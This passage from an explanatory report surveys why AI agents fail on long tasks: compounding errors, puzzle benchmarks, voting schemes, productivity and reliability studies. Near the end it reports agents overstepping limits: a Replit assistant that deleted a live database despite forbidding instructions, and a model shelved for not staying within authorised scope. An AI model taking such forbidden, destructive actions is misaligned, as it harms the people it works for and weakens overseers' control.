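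This result holds only if she can undo every mistake. If one mistake in ten is permanent, such as a wrong bill that a client has already paid and passed on to an insurer, the chance of success falls to about 75% after 200 steps and 34% after 1,000. On a long enough task, permanent mistakes determine whether an agent succeeds, so it gains most from checking just before taking an action it can't reverse.

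How often agents recover from mistakes depends heavily on the feedback they get. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. But the newer models still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information themselves. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they review it without outside evidence.

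## Can models reason through problems with many dependent steps?

In the word-adding test by Sinha and colleagues, models that wrote out their reasoning completed many times more steps than models that had to answer immediately. This is largely because of the way a model computes each token. But every written step also has to be correct. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets hard enough. Critics replied that the test was unfair, and engineers looked for ways to prevent errors in long chains of steps.

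### Why it helps to write out the steps

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, once each and in order. A layer can do many calculations at the same time, but a calculation that depends on another's result must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it produces a token.

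Suppose a coin is under one of five cups and someone swaps pairs of cups 200 times. A model that must name the final cup immediately has to work through all the swaps in one pass through its layers. It can combine some swaps in parallel, but a long enough list needs more layers than the model has. If it writes down the coin's position after each swap, it can start from that position and use all its layers again for the next one.

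In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this for transformers (the design behind nearly all language models) with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. If such a transformer answers immediately, it can solve only problems that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. If it first writes T tokens of reasoning, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly speaking, it computes the output of one gate per token and looks up earlier results in its own text.

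Researchers trained small transformers on three tasks that seem to require dependent steps, such as combining a long series of reorderings. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out the intermediate steps, but needed a very large number or failed altogether when they didn't.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a model will get each step right. Written reasoning therefore removes the limit set by the layers, but a model can still make a mistake at any step.

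According to *Think Fast* (2026), the best models still can't reliably follow a chain of more than five or six links without writing out their reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an early coding model whose success rate fell by a factor of two or three with each operation added to a chain.

### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping, and none may move backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat,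 and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The length of the Tower of Hanoi is easy to calculate. To move n discs, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

Since one disc takes one move, this gives 2^n − 1 moves. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

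Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of different sizes, with 25 attempts per model at each size. On the easiest puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which was around eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi.

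Even when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same problem size. As problems approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises to harder problems.

Success rates on the Tower of Hanoi collapse suddenly partly because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs. If every move were equally likely to be right, that would imply an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. The table uses the same accuracy for other numbers of discs and an estimate of 10 tokens per move.

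| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 |

A model could therefore go from solving nearly half the puzzles to solving almost none without becoming any worse at individual moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this account with a version of the puzzle that has shuffled disc labels, so that a memorised solution won't work. Accuracy collapsed in the same way, and the results fitted a formula for small random errors that add up.

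A constant error rate doesn't explain everything. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with ten discs, but before move 50 with twelve. It also failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, this failure would reflect brittleness on unfamiliar tasks rather than the length of the puzzle.

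### Objections to the puzzles

Alex Lawsen published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), within days and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argues that the models failed because they reached their output token limit. At 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for twelve discs but not for thirteen. This explains failures on the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than twelve discs from a revised version of their paper. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine discs, and listing the moves for nine takes only about 5,000 tokens.

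Lawsen thinks the models stopped early in these cases to keep their answers short, and quotes one model's output, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, and perhaps some of the drop in written reasoning, but not a wrong move partway through the list. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at about move 40.

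They also tested whether the random choice of tokens caused the mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when it always chose its most probable token, and solved none of the eight-disc puzzles. This rules out random choice as the main cause. It doesn't rule out small errors that add up, because the model can still miscalculate which move is best.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at about eight discs, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. Two copies taking turns did worse, and often moved discs back and forth without finishing.

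Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is stronger. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures. They later dropped these cases and pointed out that their models mostly failed with three or more pairs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs and solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four.

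Those large puzzles can be solved by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings. No such routine works when the boat holds only three people, and Gemini did worst with that boat and four or five pairs. Gemini had more trouble finding a solution to a tightly constrained puzzle than carrying out a long, repetitive plan.

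Lawsen also distinguishes knowing a method from writing out every move. He asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, but ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They are right about this puzzle, which is a standard programming exercise. But its familiarity also makes it a poor test of whether models can find a method for themselves.

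The finding that survives this dispute is therefore narrower than the title of Apple's paper suggests. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves, even when they had the method. This limitation would matter less to a client if the agent could write a program to make the moves.

### How newer models do

Newer models also struggle with long calculations when they have no tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles and models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It reports the same sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of the discs.

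Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, avoid familiar puzzles by generating random logical formulas. Each formula is a list of terms, and its output depends on whether an odd or even number of them are true. The model receives the terms found so far and a set of examples, and must work out the next term. For each example, it has to calculate and remove the effect of the known terms, leaving only the effect of the new term.

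The researchers always supply the correct earlier terms, so a model can't fail because of its own earlier mistakes. But each step takes more calculation as the list grows. At a depth of 127, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each found the next term in only 3 of 100 cases without tools. Letting models write and run code largely prevented this drop in accuracy, even in small models. Accountants similarly use spreadsheets rather than add up 10,000 entries in their heads.

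Code helps when someone can state the calculation exactly. Many steps in professional work require a judgement that only a person or a model can make, and an agent has to get these right without relying on code.

### A million steps without a mistake

One way is to ask several times and take a vote. If three independent attempts each have an error rate e, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability

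3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

With e at 1%, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. An agent then has an even chance of completing about 2,300 steps without a mistake, up from 69. This assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong attempts give the same wrong answer.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. They split the work into single moves and made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. Each call received the method, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer led every other by three votes.

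If p is the chance that one attempt is right and k is the required lead, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each attempt at a move is right 99% of the time, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the wrong move about once in a million moves. That leaves a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. Requiring a lead of four raises the chance to about 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step to stay as reliable. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong about once in 1,000 attempts, so a lead of three was enough.

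This is affordable only if the work is split into small pieces. If a call returns a list of 100 moves, each with a 99% chance of being right, the whole list is right only 37% of the time, and the wrong lists differ from one another. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, perhaps because the model's reasoning had become confused. Discarding suspicious answers mattered most on moves where several attempts would otherwise have been wrong.

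The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This result shows how to build a reliable process from an unreliable model, but the researchers supplied the method and defined the steps. Each call to the model only had to apply a rule to a position that fits on one line.

### When one step is harder than the others

Voting across attempts depends on the attempts failing at different places. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that this roughly held for the Tower of Hanoi but not for Checkers Jumping. In Checkers Jumping, OpenAI's o4-mini got nearly every move right, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few moves. In these errors, it usually chose the correct move but miscopied the board, leaving one checker out of a long row of identical ones.

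Adding votes lowers accuracy on a step that the model usually gets wrong in the same way. If each attempt is right 40% of the time and the wrong attempts agree, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. Splitting the work into single moves also prevents recovery. If a checker disappears, the next call receives only the faulty board, with no record that the checker was ever there.

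LEAD, the method Pushkin and Abbé propose, gives the model more context when the model seems to need it. The system samples the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the attempts match. If they differ, it prompts the model to predict eight moves at once, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It keeps only the predictions that match the moves already made and takes a vote among those predictions.

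The table gives o4-mini's success rates over 50 runs, by the number of checkers on each side. The puzzle with 13 checkers a side takes 195 moves.

| Method | 11 a side | 12 a side | 13 a side | Tokens per run at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 million |
| One move per call, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

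A model can be more accurate on a hard move when it starts a few moves earlier. In a larger puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when a call began at that move, and every time when the call began two moves earlier. The reason isn't entirely clear, though GPT-5.2 was generally very accurate on later moves once it got the first move of a call right.

The extra context uses many tokens. With 17 checkers a side, LEAD raised GPT-5.2's success rate to 80%, but each run took about 43.5 million tokens, or roughly 135,000 per move. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers, which would take far fewer tokens, would prevent many of the copying errors, but they haven't tested this.

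### Why voting works less well in an office

Suppose the law firm runs three copies of its agent and takes a majority vote on every entry. If none opens the addendum, all three will record the $23,500 in lawyers' fees as an expense. Their agreement would make the wrong entry look safer. LEAD wouldn't catch the error either, because it looks further only when attempts disagree.

Even a small share of shared mistakes removes most of the benefit of having copies of a model vote on each step. Suppose each copy is wrong on 1% of steps, and every copy makes the same mistake in a fifth of those cases. A majority vote of three copies then has an even chance of completing about 316 steps without an error, compared with 2,300 if all the errors were independent. Adding more copies cannot raise this above 346 steps.

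Using different models may help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that models had trouble with largely different moves. It would help less with the addendum if all the models had learned to treat lawyers' fees as an expense from similar accounts.

Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for a move in a puzzle but harder for an explanation of why legal costs rose by 8%. Explanations may give the same reason in different words, or sound alike but recommend different entries. Another model could compare them, but it would add errors of its own.

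A year-end close also lacks clear boundaries between steps. An agent that finds an unexplained payment may need to do five more things that nobody planned. If the firm splits the work too finely, the model call that classifies a fee may not include the contract that determines the fee's accounting treatment. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents vote on how to split up a task, with promising early results, but they tested this on multiplying large numbers, where it is easy to check whether the task was split correctly.

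### What models do in mathematics

Results in mathematics show that models can carry out very long arguments under the right conditions. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% when it came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

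Problems that nobody has solved are much harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose the ones he considered most significant and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

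GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Both solutions took about 15 hours of work and more than $200. When Epoch AI gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, it solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000.

The repeated attempts suggest that random slips were not the main obstacle. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but there were other problems it never solved, despite a combined 172 attempts. Voting or trying again would help little with failures like these.

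The score of 2 out of 68 probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. No mathematician had solved any of the 68 problems, so the score doesn't show that Astra is worse than people. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, many through the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

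Astra could succeed at these long arguments and still do badly at a long calculation without tools. In Epoch AI's test, the agent had algebra software and could run Lean any number of times. It could detect a failed step and try another, so a mistake on the first day didn't have to spoil the rest of the proof. Agents doing the law firm's accounts have no equivalent tool for checking their steps.

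### What remains hard without a checker

Checking a proof doesn't help anyone decide which problem to work on, and in Epoch AI's test Bloom made that choice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only barrier to a result is asking the right question. After OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, two already available models also proved one of the results.

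This is some evidence that the choice of problem had held those models back. But knowing that a problem has been solved is a large hint, because it shows the effort is worthwhile. Neither case tests whether a model would have picked a fruitful problem itself. The equivalent in an office might be noticing that the firm should review how it bills clients when the manager has asked only for a reconciliation.

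There is little direct evidence from 2026 on whether models revise a plan when they should. In the Apple experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often settled on an early wrong answer and spent its remaining tokens on it, but that model is old. In Agents' Last Exam, 30% of the failed runs that Sun and colleagues examined had the wrong strategy. The Erdős runs can't answer the question, because the harness kept each agent working until it had a proof or ran out of time or money. An agent without a proof counted as a failure whether or not it had recognised that its approach was hopeless.

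Noticing a false premise may be harder still when the request implies that a solution exists. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that had to move 18 discs in the Tower of Hanoi, with the number of moves for each disc given by the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). Those moves add up to 6,764, but the shortest solution takes 262,143, so the puzzle is impossible. The model recalled the formula for the shortest solution and wrote that the puzzle might be impossible. It then wrote that it might be missing a key insight, and repeated that sentence over and over instead of answering.

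Lawsen says that models in the Apple experiments received no credit for recognising that some river-crossing puzzles were impossible, but doesn't say how often they did. A fair test would mix possible and impossible puzzles and give credit for rejecting the impossible ones.

The Erdős test in effect does this, because it accepts disproofs as well as proofs. Two of Astra's five solutions were disproofs, so a strong model can reject a false statement when the task allows it and a program can check the answer. The law firm's agent had no program to check its answer when two matching balances made it look as if nothing was missing.

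## Which of these weaknesses holds back use at work?

A weakness holds back use at work if reducing it, while changing nothing else, would get more useful work out of agents. Suppose the law firm's agent forgets every January what it learned in December, and the manager rechecks every entry because any of them might be wrong. A better memory might change little if the firm already keeps a written guide to its books, but fewer errors would immediately free some of the manager's time.

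The ideal study would give similar firms agents that differ in only one weakness, then compare the firms' work. Most field studies instead compare work done with and without AI, which can show how much agents help but gives only indirect evidence about what limits them.

### More agents, but no more firms reporting a profit

More large companies are expanding their use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling is the stage after experiments and pilots. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

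Thirty-seven percent of respondents credited AI with any increase in their organisation's operating profit, compared with 39% in the survey by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025). Profits from AI could still have grown, because a company that doubled its gains would count only once, but the share of respondents who reported a large effect, at least 5% of operating profit, also stayed at about 6%. The question covers all AI, including chatbots.

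Meanwhile, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Either people overestimate their gains, or those gains don't show up in the company's accounts.

### From written code to released software

Software development is a good place to look for such losses because researchers can count how much work reaches each stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

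| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just as they got busier. Demirer and colleagues found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption. As a check, they also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

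They attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Their model measures this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which says how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A simple version with two equally important inputs is

Y = (½A^r + ½H^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is finished output, A is what the AI tools produce and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. If A rises to 2.8 and people also get 10% more done, output rises by 36%, which is more than any increase in code alone could achieve.

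METR (2026) reached a related conclusion in a July note on Anthropic's researchers, whose code output had risen eightfold. If code is a poor substitute for their other work, this increase implies that writing code became at least 23 times faster and that the researchers would spend most of their time on other bottlenecks. A much smaller speedup could also explain the increase if extra code were very valuable. Demirer and colleagues' low elasticity favours the first explanation, although it comes from different developers.

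A human bottleneck can still result from the agent's errors. People review code because it may be wrong, so code from an agent that made fewer mistakes would need less review. Demirer and colleagues can't separate the time spent catching errors from the time a release would take anyway. A release can also contain more changes than before, so the number of releases may understate the gain.

The researchers partly addressed this by checking whether people use the extra software. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, with a sharp rise on Apple's App Store and little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces in the study. The added apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, where an agent's work might be useful without any public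 release.

### Do developers finish sooner?

In a trial from early 2025, METR directly measured how AI affected the time that tasks took. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

METR (2026) reported a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

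METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the developers left out the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people from taking part. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that the tools are useful, since they gave up pay to keep using them.

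Other methods give larger but less trustworthy figures. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions would have taken without AI, and got time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven of its own staff. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about the value of their work. The median answers were that AI had raised it by a factor of 1.4 to 2, according to METR's summary of its research. It is better to ask about value than time saved, because if AI builds a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day, but nobody would have spent a day on it, the worker hasn't gained a day's worth of value.

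### When checking costs more than it saves

Whether an agent saves time depends on how long its work takes to check as well as on how often it succeeds. Suppose a job takes a person four hours and checking the agent's version takes one. The person catches every failure and then does the whole job herself. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

1 + 4(1 − p)

Her average time is less than four hours only if p is above 25%. At 25%, she spends one hour checking and an average of three hours redoing failed work. The average total falls to three hours at 50% and 1.4 hours at 90%.

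More generally, if the job takes T hours and checking takes c, the agent saves time when p is greater than c/T. Several things change this threshold:

- *Briefing the agent.* If the manager also spends an hour explaining how the firm works, the threshold rises from 25% to 50%.
- *Repairing instead of redoing.* If she can fix a failed attempt in two hours, the agent saves time even if it never succeeds, because checking and repair take three hours together.
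- *The agent's price.* If her time costs $50 an hour and each attempt costs $50, the agent saves money only above 50%.
- *Mistakes that she misses.* Suppose she catches 90% of failures, and each one she misses costs the equivalent of 40 hours. The threshold is then about 61%.

The last figure assumes that she would make no mistakes herself, so it is a little unfair to the agent. But it shows why the misplaced $23,500 matters so much. The balances agreed, so a quick check would have missed the error.

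The formula also implies that a firm could gain as much from better checking tools as from a better agent. With a success rate of 50%, halving the checking time cuts the average job from 3 hours to 2.5. Raising the success rate to 62.5% instead has the same effect.

### Success once and success every time

The manager could skip some checks if she knew which jobs the agent would get right. Average success rates don't tell her this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency by running the same task several times. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

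(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The table compares two agents that both succeed on 80% of attempts. The first gets the same 80% of tasks right every time and always fails the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every task.

| | Same tasks right every time | 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
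| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Average chance of at least one success in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |
| Average chance of five successes in five attempts | 80% | 33% |

The firm could learn which jobs to give the first agent and mostly leave it alone, but would have to check the second agent's work every time.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. From τ-bench, they used only the 26 tasks whose answers other researchers had verified. Consistency was low for all the models, including those much more accurate than their predecessors. Over 24 months of model releases, an overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

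That score combines consistency with two other measures. One is *robustness*, which compares an agent's success before and after a change that shouldn't matter. Most agents coped well with failed tools and reordered data, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. This brittleness would affect almost any office, because managers phrase the same request in different ways.

The other measure, *predictability*, concerns the agent's confidence in its own work. Recent models are better calibrated. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which fifth of its work is wrong. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures had not improved noticeably on GAIA, and it had got worse in some of the latest models tested. In the four-hour job, an agent with an 80%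 success rate takes 1.8 hours of the person's time if she checks everything, but only 0.8 hours if it reliably hands back the jobs it would get wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian found that agents were much more consistent on METR's software tasks, usually succeeding at a given task every time or failing it every time. Those tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, which makes consistent results more likely. The newest models in the reliability study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were from the first half of 2026, so later models may do better.

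Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. This helps explain why programmers adopted agents early, since a person usually reviews code before anyone uses it.

### Research projects that ended in rejection

Some failures would remain even if checking took no effort. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credits for computing. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work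 as if reviewing it for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents, while people fixed only one software fault in the harness. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

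The agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own, so lack of knowledge was probably not the main cause. The agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked datasets, abandoned the most ambitious ideas within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

The agents also had feedback. Other AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later criticised, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for model use unspent, so money wasn't the limit either.

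Some of these failures look like losing track over a long task. The agents ignored instructions about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. The agents' failure to rethink a weak plan is harder to classify. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether it reflects poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to give up an early commitment. An agent that learned more from each round of criticism might have done better, but so might one with better judgement at the start.

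These results call for caution because the study covers two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Producing a good conference paper is also more demanding than most office work. The original harness doesn't seem to have caused the failures, since a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness failed in similar ways.

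Agents do better when people define the task and stay involved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). How much this limits the system depends on the kind of help it needs, because answering one question takes a minute but finding a flaw in the method may take most of the day.

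### Half a million lines in eleven days

The rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, shows how much agents can do in better conditions. Jarred Sumner, the engineer who started Bun, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Agents under his direction rewrote 535,496 lines in 11 days.

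The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once, in four groups, each with its own copy of the code. Each set of changes went through two reviews for faults before an agent saved it. The agents translated everything in about two days, but none of the program compiled at that point. They then worked through about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours.

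Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a developer's account of its own product. But there is outside evidence that the result works. In July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the released version of Claude Code and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

An agent with a fixed error rate and no way to correct its mistakes could not have finished a job of this size. The project succeeded because mistakes were easy to find and fix. The old program already defined what the new one had to do, the work divided into files, and the compiler listed many of the remaining errors. Sumner also knew the program well enough to tell the agents how to proceed. The agents didn't have to learn unwritten habits or judge what a client would like. The Bun rewrite is therefore good evidence that errors over many steps stop being the main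 limit once work is easy to check, but it can't show what would happen in a year-end close, where no compiler can detect a fee recorded in the wrong account.

### Reasons outside the three weaknesses

Missing context can produce the same failure as poor learning. An agent that doesn't know about the addendum will misclassify the fees however well it learns. Unlike poor learning, missing context is a problem a firm can address today by putting its rules in writing, though this takes someone's time. An agent that retained what it learned would need each explanation only once, so better learning would be most valuable where briefing takes longest.

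*Integration* means fitting agents into the way a company works. In the McKinsey survey, nearly three quarters of the respondents who reported large effects on profit said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the survey, thinks the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. Companies that were already well run may be better at both redesign and profit, so the comparison doesn't show that redesign caused the gains. McKinsey also sells advice on such changes. But an agent that prepares 50 reports a day won't raise profits if one manager can approve only ten.

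About 20% of respondents said that operating costs had restricted their use of AI. Among those reporting large profit effects, 18% had restricted coding agents because of cost, compared with 6% of the others. Cost therefore seems to matter most to companies that have already found a good use for agents. If agents became more capable, cost might limit more companies.

*Liability* mainly increases the time people spend checking. An accountant who signs a firm's books is responsible for them whether she or an agent prepared them, so she may have to check all of the agent's work even if it is right 99% of the time. None of the field studies here measures how much use this prevents.

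An agent could learn quickly, handle unfamiliar cases and make few errors, yet still take *unauthorised actions*. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding this. In their tests on τ-bench, recent models broke the rules less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. But even a rare violation can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

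This is more direct evidence than most of the productivity studies provide, because a company withheld a model it had intended to sell. But it concerns only one model, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The obstacle delayed the use of a stronger model but did not end the use of agents.

### How strong is the case against each weakness?

The evidence is strongest for *errors over many steps*, though still only moderate. Demirer and colleagues found that gains shrink at the stages where people review and release code, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are too inconsistent to leave unchecked. The Bun rewrite shows large gains where software makes many errors easy to find. None of these studies varied the error rate alone, but they suggest that the damage comes less from the number of errors than from the difficulty of finding them.

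The evidence that *brittleness* holds back use at work is weaker. Agents' sensitivity to reworded instructions is a clear fault, but nobody has measured how much work real offices lose because of it. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents succeeded at engineering but failed at research. Brittleness could explain this, since training covers far more engineering, but research is also harder and slower to check, which could explain it too. Uptake is similarly ambiguous. Demirer and colleagues call software by far the most advanced use of generative AI and warn that their estimates may not apply elsewhere, but software is both well covered in training and easy to test, and either could explain its lead.

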